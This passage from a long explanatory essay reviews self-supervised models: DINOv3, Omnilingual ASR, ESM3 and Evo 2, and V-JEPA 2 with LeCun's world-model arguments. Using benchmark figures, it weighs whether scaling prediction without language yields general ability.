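The researchers then built full systems around the frozen network. For object detection, which means drawing a box around each object and naming it, they trained a detector with 100 million parameters. It scored 66.1 on the standard COCO test, against 66.0 for the best earlier system, whose developers had trained about two billion parameters. On a version of the test with unusual images, the gap was wider, at 66.4 to 64.0. Their segmentation system scored 63.0 on ADE20k, tying the best earlier one. For estimating relative depth, they trained the add-on only on computer-generated scenes, and it beat earlier systems on nearly every measure across five collections of real images.

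These add-ons can be large. The one for segmentation has 927 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on about 260,000 labelled images. So one set of features can serve many tasks, but most tasks still need labels and further training, though a few need less. For example, a hand-written procedure that groups similar patches, with no further training, located an object correctly in 66.1% of images in one collection using DINOv3's features, compared with 14.2% using the Perception Encoder's.

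An independent test supports the claim that DINOv3's features transfer. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) used frozen networks to recognize the stages of eye operations on video. The two larger DINOv3 models beat a standard network trained with labels in all five splits of the data, while the smaller one roughly matched it. On videos where motion matters more than objects, DINOv3 scores below V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on video.

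### Measuring trees from satellite images

Forest managers and climate scientists use tree height to help estimate how much carbon a forest stores. Lasers mounted on aircraft measure height well but cover limited areas, so researchers train neural networks to estimate it from satellite images.

Siméoni and colleagues trained a second 6.7-billion-parameter network from scratch on 493 million satellite images, with almost the same settings as for the Instagram photographs. They then froze it and used laser measurements to train an add-on to estimate tree height. On a French test covering 87,000 square kilometres, the average error was 2.02 metres, compared with 2.42 for an earlier self-supervised network built for this task. The new network did no better than the earlier one on images from São Paulo, where its error was 5.5 metres against 5.4.

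The network trained on web photographs had an error of 2.17 metres on the French test, so it also beat the earlier specialised network. On a set of other satellite tasks, such as classifying land use and outlining fields, it did slightly better on average than DINOv3's satellite version. Training on images like those in the task seems to help much more with physical measurement than with recognizing what is in the picture. In March 2026, researchers used DINOv3 to make a new global map of tree height, *CHMv2* (2026).

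### Captions against pixels

The main rival to this approach is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that a photograph and its caption get similar lists of numbers and mismatched pairs get different ones. CLIP can then name what an image shows without a trained add-on. A user writes "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's.

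The case for training on captions is that they link images to language. They also contain information about what people consider worth mentioning, which pixels alone don't. DINOv3 has no link to words until one is added. Siméoni and colleagues added one by training a text network on image-caption pairs to match a smaller, frozen version of DINOv3. The combination picked the right ImageNet category for 82.3% of images, against 83.5% for a Perception Encoder of the same size. The gap was much larger in finding the right caption for a photograph, where the combination scored 63.7% and the Perception Encoder 75.9%.

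Defenders of self-supervision reply that such comparisons do not separate the effect of captions from the effect of the training data. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) points out that the two families of models also differ in how much data they learn from. An early study discussed in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) found that CLIP was about as robust to unusual images as a network trained with ordinary labels on the same pool of photographs, which suggests that the photographs mattered more than the language. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Meta researchers trained both kinds of model on the same images. The self-supervised networks improved faster as models and datasets grew, and they matched CLIP at answering questions about pictures, which had been a clear weakness of self-supervised models.

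This reply is strong on the quality of the visual features but leaves two gaps. The shared images came from a collection whose makers chose images by their captions, so language still influenced what the networks saw. Systems that answer questions about pictures also usually pair the image network with a language model, which supplies the words. The same study's largest network scored 42.7 on Siméoni and colleagues' segmentation test, below the smaller DINOv2's 49.5, so size alone did not produce good patch features.

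Self-supervised training needs fewer resources than training on captions. DINOv3's main run processed about 4.1 billion photographs (a million batches of 4,096), whereas the largest Perception Encoder trained on 86 billion image-caption samples. The run used 47 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 160 for MetaCLIP, an earlier model trained on captions. However, Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole project took 9 million GPU hours, nearly 150 times as many as the main run.

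Most satellite images and tissue slides also have no captions, and captions rarely describe where each edge lies. Captions still help with naming and searching everyday photographs. DINOv3 remains the newest model in its line, according to *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026), so it is still the model to compare against.

### Learning from masked audio

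Speech raises the same question in a sharper form, because transcripts are abundant for a few dozen languages and almost absent for thousands. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, built on *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), a method that learns from recordings alone:

1. Convert the recording into a sequence of lists of numbers, one every 20 milliseconds.
2. Make a simplified copy of each list by choosing the nearest entry from a learned codebook, a fixed stock of typical sounds. In the original design there are 102,400 possible combinations, according to *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024).
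3. Hide about half of the sequence, in stretches of a fifth of a second.
4. Have a transformer read the rest and produce a guess for each hidden position.
5. Compare the guess with 101 candidates, which are the true simplified sound and 100 others from hidden positions in the same recording. Adjust the network to make the true one the closest match.

In symbols, with c for the guess, q for the true sound and sim for similarity:

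Loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)) / Σ exp(sim(c, candidate)) ]

A network that guesses at random gives each candidate a probability of 1/101, so its loss is ln 101, about 4.6. The task itself discourages collapse, because if the network used the same codebook entry for every sound, all 101 candidates would be identical and the loss could never fall below 4.6. An additional penalty encourages the network to use the whole codebook.

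Before 2025, the largest published speech networks of this kind had about 2 billion parameters. Keren and colleagues trained four sizes, from 317 million to 6.5 billion, on 4.3 million hours of speech. The recordings cover 1,239 identified languages and include 460,000 hours with no language label. They then fine-tuned each network on transcribed speech and measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a percentage of the length of the correct text. On a test covering 102 languages, the rate fell with each increase in size, though by less each time, from 12.0% for the smallest network to 8.9%, 8.0% and 7.5%.

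More unlabelled speech helped too. Earlier networks with just under a billion parameters, pretrained on under half a million hours of speech, had an error rate of 10.2% on this test after the same fine-tuning. The Omnilingual network of that size had an error rate of 8.9%.

### How much transcribed speech it still needs

The full system adds a decoder with 1.2 billion parameters that writes the transcript one character at a time, using the same next-token loss as a language model. The system covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognizer had supported before. In one evaluation, 78% of 1,570 languages had a character error rate of 10% or less. This is a loose standard because, if errors fell at random, a 10% rate would put at least one error in about four out of ten five-letter words.

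Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of transcribed speech. About 95% of languages with more than ten hours of it had an error rate below 10%. Of the 546 languages with less than ten hours, only 36% had an error rate that low, and the average was 18.0%. Keren and colleagues give the total amount of transcribed speech as 120,710 hours, although the sources they list add up to 177,700. By either figure, there was at least 24 times as much unlabelled speech.

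The Omnilingual ASR team paid native speakers to record and transcribe 3,350 hours of speech in 348 languages. To measure the effect, they trained a version without this speech and some recordings from a Mozilla project. The error rate on languages that were new to the system was 47% without the added data and 22.6% with it. Self-supervised learning from hundreds of languages evidently doesn't teach a system how people write down a language when it has had no transcribed examples.

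OpenAI's speech recognizer, Whisper, learned from about 5 million hours of web audio with loosely matched text. On a test in eight well-resourced European languages, its error rate was 2.0%, compared with 2.4% for Omnilingual. On another test covering 81 languages, Whisper's average error rate was 22.6% and Omnilingual's was 5.6%. Training on labels works slightly better where they are abundant, but self-supervision followed by training on some labels works far better across the other languages.

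To handle unsupported languages, Keren and colleagues trained a version of Omnilingual ASR that takes a few recordings with their transcripts as examples before it transcribes a new one. They tested it on 32 languages left out of the transcribed training data, although the underlying network may have been trained on audio from some of them. The standard model, which gets no examples, had an error rate of 31.0% on these languages, and the new version had an error rate of 14.4% when given ten examples. For the German phrase "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), the standard model wrote "vas komt als nekstes" and the new version wrote "was komt als nächstes". Both transcriptions roughly match the sounds, but the examples corrected some of the spelling.

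The other option is further training on a few hours of transcribed speech. For Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany, training on nine hours of speech cut the error rate of a mid-sized model from 4.9% to 1.8%. For Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, 7.6 hours of speech cut it only from 32% to 29%. In December 2025 the team released more accurate versions and one that handles recordings of any length, according to its *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library*.

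### How general the features are

This wide transfer is evidence for self-supervised learning as a route to general perception. One training recipe worked on holiday photographs, satellite images and, with small changes, cancer tissue, and one speech network was a useful starting point for over a thousand languages. Seeing and hearing are two of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so this is progress on part of that definition.

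Neither network can follow instructions, however. GPT-3 learned to predict text and takes instructions as text, so a new task needs only a new prompt. DINOv3 turns pixels into lists of numbers, and somebody has to train or write a program that turns those numbers into boxes, depths or names. Omnilingual needed both an add-on and further training of the network itself. When Keren and colleagues froze the network in one version of their experiment with unseen languages, the error rate rose from 19.3% to 26.5%, about as bad as a simple baseline without examples.

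Part of the explanation may be that text is a kind of supervision. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) tested how well small trained probes could retrieve sentences from the outputs of speech networks. Omnilingual's largest self-supervised network captured some meaning from sound alone and had the best average score among self-supervised networks on recordings of the Bible in 48 languages, but versions fine-tuned on transcripts scored much higher. A probe trained on Hindi worked well on Urdu, but one trained on English did badly on Hindi.

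Someone who thinks scale is enough could answer that human vision can't follow instructions by itself either, and that the rest of the brain makes use of it. Similarly, a DINOv3-like network connected to a language model can answer questions about pictures, as the experiments with matched data showed. This makes self-supervised perception a plausible component of a complete system. But the flexibility comes from the language model, so these two cases provide little evidence that prediction without human language would produce general ability on its own.

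## Proteins and DNA: ESM3 and Evo 2

Proteins and DNA can be written as strings of letters from a small alphabet, so they resemble text more than photographs do, but no person wrote them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. DNA uses four letters, called nucleotides, and many genes contain instructions for building proteins. Researchers can train a model on these sequences almost exactly as they would on English, so biology is a good test of what prediction can achieve without human explanations in the data.

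### Why likely sequences tend to work

An organism with a badly broken protein usually leaves fewer descendants, so sequence databases mostly contain proteins that work. Suppose position 40 of a protein lies deep inside the folded chain, away from water. A water-attracting amino acid there would make the protein unstable, so nearly all related proteins in living organisms have a water-repelling one. A model that has to predict the amino acid at position 40 lowers its loss by learning this pattern, without being given any information about folding.

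Sequences also contain evidence about shape. Two positions far apart in the chain may touch once it folds. If a mutation makes the amino acid at one position bulkier, the protein may need a smaller one at the other, so the two tend to change together across species. A model that uses one to predict the other has learned something about which parts touch. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* describes how ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, learned enough from about 60 million sequences for a second network to predict three-dimensional structures from its outputs. The second network was trained on known structures.

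The reasoning is weaker in the other direction, because an unlikely sequence may be broken or may just never have evolved. There are about 10²⁹⁸ possible chains of 229 amino acids, and almost none of them have ever existed in living things.

### ESM3 and a new fluorescent protein

ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale published in *Science* in January 2025, is an attempt to reach some of those untried sequences. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a model with 98 billion parameters, trained on billions of proteins with over 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's total. For each protein, the researchers wrote the sequence, structure and known functions as tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in. Laboratories have determined relatively few structures and functions, so the researchers added hundreds of millions of computer-predicted ones. A figure in Astrobiology's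 *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025) shows that test loss fell as training compute increased, across versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters.

The best-known test used green fluorescent protein (GFP), which makes some jellyfish glow and which biologists attach to other proteins to track them. GFP is hard to design because the folded chain has to rearrange its own atoms into the part that emits light. The researchers gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids at the core of a natural GFP, and the model generated the rest. They made and tested 96 candidates in the laboratory. *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports about 17 successes among 88 designs. One of them, B8, was only 57% identical to tagRFP, a known fluorescent protein, but was 50 times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to start glowing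 properly.

Starting from B8, the researchers generated and tested 96 more proteins. The brightest, esmGFP, was about as bright as natural GFPs. It differs from its nearest natural relative at 96 of its 229 positions, so 58% of the sequence is the same. Earlier laboratory and machine learning methods had changed up to about 20% of the sequence. The "500 million years of evolution" in the paper's title is EvolutionaryScale's estimate of how long natural proteins would take to drift that far apart, not a history that the model simulated.

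ESM3 is very unlikely to have copied esmGFP, and 96 random changes would almost certainly have destroyed the protein. But the researchers chose the target, supplied its critical core and used two rounds of laboratory tests to find the candidate that worked best.

### Evo 2 and the scoring of variants

Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a base model predicts the next piece of text. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that the non-profit institute and NVIDIA trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. Evo 2 can read up to a million nucleotides at once, which is useful because a stretch of DNA can control a gene far away from it.

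One use is to judge whether a change in someone's DNA is harmful. The human gene BRCA1 contains instructions for a protein that repairs DNA, and some variants of it raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. NVIDIA's *Zero-shot prediction of BRCA1 variant effects with Evo 2* shows the calculation on 3,893 single-letter variants whose effects other researchers had measured in the laboratory. For one variant, which changes a T to an A, the smallest version of Evo 2 gives these results:

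1. Take a stretch of 8,192 letters of normal DNA around the position, and make a copy with the one letter changed.
2. Run the model over both stretches and record the probability it gives to each letter, given the letters before it.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities. The normal stretch gets −1.032214 and the altered one −1.032696.
4. Subtract the normal average from the altered one, which gives −0.000482.
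5. Repeat for every variant and rank them. The lowest scores are the predicted harmful ones.

The difference looks tiny because it is an average over thousands of letters. Multiplied by the length of the stretch, it comes to about −3.95, which means the model assigns the normal sequence about 50 times the probability of the altered one. This result uses no labels at any step, and it agrees with the laboratory finding that the variant stops the protein working.

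NVIDIA measured the ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful variant gets a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The 1-billion-parameter version reached 0.74 and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 0.87. Arc Institute reports a different measure, over 90% accuracy at separating harmless BRCA1 mutations from potentially harmful ones.

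NVIDIA's test doesn't include a specialised tool for comparison, and comparisons elsewhere are mixed. *Computational Characterization of Pathogenic LMNA Missense Variants* reports results on ClinVar, a public archive of human variants and their effects on health. Within genes, Evo 2 beat established tools on insertions, deletions and similar changes, and was competitive but not the best on single-letter changes. AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's tool for judging changes to single amino acids, cannot score insertions or deletions, but it can be much stronger than Evo 2 on the changes it was built for. *Beyond the Black Box* compared several tools on ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood-vessel disorder, and found an AUROC of 0.935 for AlphaMissense and 0.708 for the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. That comparison covers only 39 variants, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

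Evo 2's advantage is its range. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports that the model learned without labels to represent the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. After further training on thousands of related genomes, it also designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 the researchers tested worked. For safety, the researchers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The model's general knowledge of DNA did not make up for the missing examples, and its attempts at the proteins of dangerous viruses were effectively random.

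### Bigger protein models stopped improving

The evidence against scale comes mainly from ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments in which biologists made many altered versions of a protein and measured how well each worked. Models score the same versions, and a rank correlation compares the order of their scores with the order of the measurements, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

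In 2022, *ProGen2* had already found that this ability, tested on an earlier set of experiments, peaked at 764 million parameters and then fell. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list the same pattern in three later families:

| Family | Sizes that did better (parameters) | Larger sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
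| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 and 3 billion | 10 and 46 billion |

In a May 2025 blog post, Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, asked whether protein language models had hit a scaling wall. The blogger arogozhnikov (2026) summarizes his answer as yes. Performance levelled off at about a billion parameters and declined after five billion, and Evo 2 was near the bottom of the rankings. The best methods combined protein structures with alignments, which line up a protein's relatives from many species to show which amino acids occur at each position. Even simple methods that used both kinds of information beat models with billions of parameters.

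Work from 2026 has raised the scores without reversing this. *Towards A Generative Protein Evolution Machine with DPLM-Evo* (2026) reports the best result among models that read one sequence at a time, then improves it by fitting the model's outputs to an alignment-based method. In *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026), Tan, Tian and colleagues used alignments and predicted structures to adjust the scores of frozen models, which improved all 71 set-ups they tried. Their best system combines six versions of ProSST, a structure-reading model, and scores 0.556 on ProteinGym, against 0.518 for the best official baseline. According to arogozhnikov, ProSST works best at only about 110 million parameters.

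### Why a lower loss stopped helping

Hou and colleagues trace the decline to overconfidence. A protein model scores a change by comparing the probabilities of the new and the normal amino acid at that position:

Score = log p(new) − log p(normal)

Take a harmless change on a protein's surface and a ruinous one in its core, with invented probabilities for three models:

| Model | Surface: p(normal), p(new) | Score | Core: p(normal), p(new) | Score | Average loss |
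|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Medium | 0.20, 0.10 | −0.7 | 0.90, 0.005 | −5.2 | 0.86 |
| Huge | 0.99, 0.0005 | −7.6 | 0.99, 0.0005 | −7.6 | 0.01 |

The huge model has by far the lowest loss, but only the medium model distinguishes the two changes. The huge model predicts the existing sequence so well that it scores every alternative as equally bad.

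About 20% of mutations damage PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours. The ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters ranked PTEN mutations best, with a correlation of 0.55 in an experiment on cell growth. The smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion, both scored below 0.3. The largest gave the normal amino acid a probability close to one at almost every position. Across 154 experiments, Hou and colleagues found that models did best when they gave the normal amino acids a probability of about 0.3, and that model size made little difference among those that did.

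It is less clear why some proteins get such high probabilities. Memorization could explain this, but the increase in probability from smaller to larger models had no clear link to how many relatives a protein had in the training data, or how similar those relatives were. Chance plays a part, since five models that differed only in their random starting conditions gave noticeably different probabilities for about a tenth of the proteins.

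The training data may also be at fault. *Protein Language Models*, the AMPLIFY paper, points out that the argument for scaling assumes sequence databases accurately represent which proteins work. The databases also strongly reflect shared ancestry and which species biologists happened to sequence. A model that predicts sequences better also learns these biases, which lowers its loss without making it better at judging mutations. Alignments avoid part of this problem by counting within a single protein family.

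### Replies from the defenders of scale

Scoring mutations by probability may be a poor test of what a large model has learned. Hou and colleagues do not expect the same decline when researchers train a model further on laboratory measurements, because its predictions then need not come from probabilities. Bhatnagar et al. (2025), in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, found that larger ProGen3 models gained more from such data and produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families. EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, and that their advantage grew after further training.

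DNA models offer similar evidence. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a small classifier on Evo 2's frozen features and reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar. The classifier beat protein-based tools and also worked on laboratory data for BRCA1. Evo 2 evidently contains information that its probabilities alone do not capture, but the classifier needed labels to extract it.

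Others object to the benchmark, ProteinGym, because it averages very different experiments into one number. Carlin notes that some of these experiments involve re-engineering a protein to work with a new molecule, and the models get no information about that molecule. This limits how high any model that reads only sequences can score, but it explains less well why bigger models in the same family score worse on the same experiments.

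### What biology adds to the case for scale

These replies are convincing about design and further training, but they leave in doubt the strong claim that a lower loss brings better abilities in any domain. Larger protein models kept getting better at the task they trained on while getting worse at a use that researchers cared about, much as DINOv3's patch features declined during long training. For text, too, *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis of 46 tasks, only 39% of which showed predictable scaling.

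Text may still be a special case, because people have written down worked answers to most of the problems that users bring to a language model. arogozhnikov argues that this is why longer training on text helped. A protein database contains no discussion of how stable each protein is or what it binds to. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt can appear without training on human language. Arc Institute describes work by Breslow and colleagues in which Evo 2 did this better than language models of similar size. But Evo 2 cannot follow an instruction in English or explain what a gene does.

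To predict the effects of mutations, models may now benefit more from laboratory measurements than from additional sequences. In an experiment on one protein family that arogozhnikov recounts, a set of laboratory results improved a model as much as a decade of newly collected natural sequences.

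## Video and the physical world: V-JEPA 2 and the case against language models

GPT-3 owed its flexibility to text, and the image and speech networks became much more flexible once researchers connected them to words. Yann LeCun thinks this reliance on text will hold the field back. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start a company that builds world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. He thinks language models are useful products but will not lead to human-like intelligence, and that a machine should learn about the world mainly by watching it, as babies and animals seem to do.

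### Why predicting text might not be enough

People rarely write down that a sleeve can catch on a door handle, because readers already know it. A child learns such things by looking, touching and falling over. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received roughly as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. Critics reply that video is very repetitive, so counting bytes exaggerates what it teaches, and that people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. But blind children still move around and handle objects, so their example weakens the argument about vision more than the argument about the senses in general.

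LeCun thinks that training a model to predict the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next token, wastes most of the effort. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame, and much of the detail in any frame is unpredictable. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree, and 4,000 pixels of the next frame show leaves, each equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The best guess for each is grey (0.5), which has a squared error of 0.25, so the leaves add 1,000 to the loss whatever the model learns. The ball covers 50 pixels. A model that puts it in the wrong place gets 100 pixels completely wrong, 50 where it drew the ball and 50 where the ball really is, which adds 100 to the loss. Learning how balls roll therefore cuts the loss by only 9%, from 1,100 to 1,000.

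The unavoidable 1,000 does no harm by itself, since no change to the parameters can reduce it. Detail that a model can partly predict, such as the texture of bark, is a bigger problem. A model can greatly lower its loss by learning to draw bark, so it may use much of its limited capacity on that. Modern video generators avoid grey blur by producing one plausible future at a time, but they still have to draw the leaves and bark.

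In LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, the network predicts a representation of the next moment, so it can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, summarize the reasoning as "Pixels are not state". But the network could also leave out everything, which is the collapse problem, and the loss doesn't specify that balls matter and leaves don't.

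LeCun has two further objections to language models. The first is that their errors accumulate, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. However, the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one makes the answer wrong. A model can correct a mistake and still reach the right answer, as models trained to write long chains of reasoning often do. The second objection is that a language model has no separate component for predicting the consequences of an action. A machine with a world model can simulate several actions and choose the best before it moves.

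### How V-JEPA 2 learns from video

Meta released V-JEPA 2, the largest test of LeCun's proposal so far described here, in June 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which LeCun helped to lead. One step goes like this:

1. Cut a video clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long.
2. Remove some of the blocks, and have a network called the encoder turn the rest into lists of numbers.
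3. Have a smaller network, the predictor, guess the lists for the missing blocks, given only where and when each block belongs.
4. Run a slowly updated copy of the encoder over the complete clip to get the target lists.
5. Adjust the encoder and the predictor to shrink the gap between guesses and targets.

In symbols, with E for the encoder, E′ for its slow copy and P for the predictor:

Loss = ‖P(positions, E(visible blocks)) − E′(whole clip)‖₁

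The subscript 1 means that the loss adds up absolute differences. The loss covers only the missing blocks. No gradient flows into the slow copy, which helps prevent collapse.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube. As with DINOv3, the researchers filtered the raw collection to resemble standard research collections, which improved the features. They measured the effect of scale by average accuracy on six recognition tests with a frozen encoder. Using eleven times as many videos added 1.0 point, going from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5, and training nearly three times as long added 0.8. With sharper and longer clips as well, the average reached 88.2%. The gains were modest for the extra resources.

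V-JEPA 2 did best on tasks that depend on motion. Something-Something v2 contains short clips of hands doing things to objects, where the object alone isn't enough to identify the action. V-JEPA 2 identified the action in 77.3% of clips, against 69.7% for the best rival video encoder and 55.4% for the Perception Encoder, which learned from captions. Caption-trained models still did better on ImageNet photographs. A small classifier also used V-JEPA 2's features to forecast what a person filmed in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for a system built on a language model with several times as many parameters. These results support LeCun's claim that prediction without words can teach a network about motion. To answer questions about videos, though, V-JEPA 2 needed a language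 model and 88.5 million images and videos paired with text.

### Planning a robot's movements

The pretrained model fills in missing parts of a video but doesn't predict the effects of a robot's movements. To add this ability, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for the task or for success. Each frame came with the position, orientation and opening of the robot's gripper, and the change in these values from one frame to the next served as the action. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), uses the preceding frames and actions to predict the representation of the frame a quarter of a second ahead.

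The robot then plans by search:

1. Take a photograph that shows the goal, such as a cup in a new place, and have the encoder turn it and the current camera image into representations.
2. Draw 800 random movements, each at most about 13 centimetres long.
3. Predict the representation that would follow each movement, and measure its distance from the goal's representation.
4. Keep the best movements and draw 800 new ones from around their average. Repeat this for ten rounds.
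5. Make the resulting movement, take a new image and plan again.

Suppose the gripper has to go 10 centimetres to the right, and the program draws only four movements per round. The first four are −6, −1, 4 and 8, which would miss by 16, 11, 6 and 2. The program keeps the best two, 4 and 8, and draws four more around their average of 6, getting 3, 5, 8 and 11. The best two are now 8 and 11, with an average of 9.5. The real program compares representations instead of distances in centimetres, so it works only if the representations get steadily closer as the gripper approaches its target, which they mostly did. In one test where the right movement was 10 centimetres, the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5 in the correct direction. Planning again after each movement makes up for such errors.

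Assran and colleagues tested the model, without further training, on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had trained on over a million recorded robot movements and then on all of Droid, while V-JEPA 2-AC's robot training used about 23,000 movements. Each figure below averages ten attempts in each laboratory.

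| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The Decoder's *Meta's latest model highlights the challenge AI faces in long-term planning* reported success rates of 65% to 80% for tasks like these, which leaves out the box that the robot usually failed to grasp. The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp. Chance may explain some of the difference, since each figure comes from 20 attempts. So may the extra help in the longer task, where the robot got three photographs in turn, showing the gripper already holding the object, the object near its destination,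 and the object in place.

Those photographs supply part of the plan, since somebody had to decide how to split the task and take a picture of each stage. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked. Planning further ahead without such help is hard, partly because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially, and partly because small errors add up when the model predicts from its own predictions. LeCun criticizes language models for the same accumulation of error, and predicting representations doesn't remove it.

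The researchers also ran the search with Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA that they had trained further on the Droid recordings. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose one movement from 800 candidates in all, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose from 8,000, which makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. Picking up and placing an object takes 18 movements, so one attempt would last over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos never completed the task. These results support LeCun's claim about wasted effort, though Cosmos also works with compressed video, not raw pixels, and nobody is known to have used it for robot control before.

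### Tests of physical plausibility

Babies look longer at events that should be impossible, and psychologists use this to find out what babies expect. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) adapts the method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model processes two nearly identical videos. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never reappears. The researchers measure how far the model's predictions are from what happens next, and they take the video with the larger error as the model's choice for the impossible one. V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on a benchmark called IntPhys, where guessing gives 50%, but in only 62% on a second benchmark. Models that predict pixels and language models that accept video scored much closer to chance.

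*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder test from Meta, uses more complex virtual scenes to check whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and not pass through each other. Most models scored at chance, while people were nearly perfect. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) acknowledged a notable gap between people and the best models, including V-JEPA 2. The 98% score therefore seems to depend on simple scenes, and a model can be useful for planning a grasp without having a baby's general expectations about objects.

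One explanation could be that YouTube videos are the wrong training data. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports training V-JEPA on video of everyday scenes from cameras worn by three young children. This did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2. The recordings were a tiny fraction of the usual amount of training video, so much more of it might still help. But the result is some evidence against the idea that today's architecture can learn intuitive physics just from seeing what a child sees. It doesn't show whether the model also needs touch and action, a better architecture or something children are born with.

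LeCun's group has since worked on world models that are simpler and need less compute. V-JEPA 2-AC uses a large encoder that is trained in advance and then frozen, so the encoder learns nothing from the robot's actions. *LeWorldModel* (March 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels, on recordings of actions and their results. Its loss has only two terms, the error in predicting the next representation and LeJEPA's safeguard against collapse. The model has about 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It showed that joint training can be stable without the slow copy of the encoder, and it planned successfully in simulated control tasks. These tasks are far simpler than working in a kitchen, so LeWorldModel improved the method but did not show that it leads to general ability.

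### Video generators as general models

Google DeepMind's results with Veo 3, which generates video from written instructions, are evidence in favor of predicting detail. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, and treated the video it produced as its answer. To solve a maze, for example, the model has to show something moving along the correct path. Veo 3 could also outline objects, detect edges, edit images and simulate the use of tools, without being trained specifically for these tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues think video generators are on the way to doing for vision what early large language models did for language, which was to handle many separate tasks with one model.

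If they are right, LeCun's objection to generating every detail is too strong. A model that has to draw the leaves may still learn how the ball rolls if it is big enough to do both. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 need a new add-on for most new tasks, whereas Veo 3 needs only a new instruction. Veo 3 can take instructions because it trained on videos with written descriptions, so its generality comes partly from language, as with the image models.

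*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested several video generators on a wider set of reasoning problems and found them unreliable on their own. The generators kept short scenes coherent but did badly on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They can also produce a convincing video of a wrong answer. Neither study tested robots acting on the generated videos, so the results don't refute LeCun's argument that search works better with compact representations. The four minutes Cosmos needed per movement are evidence for his argument.

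### Language models that control robots

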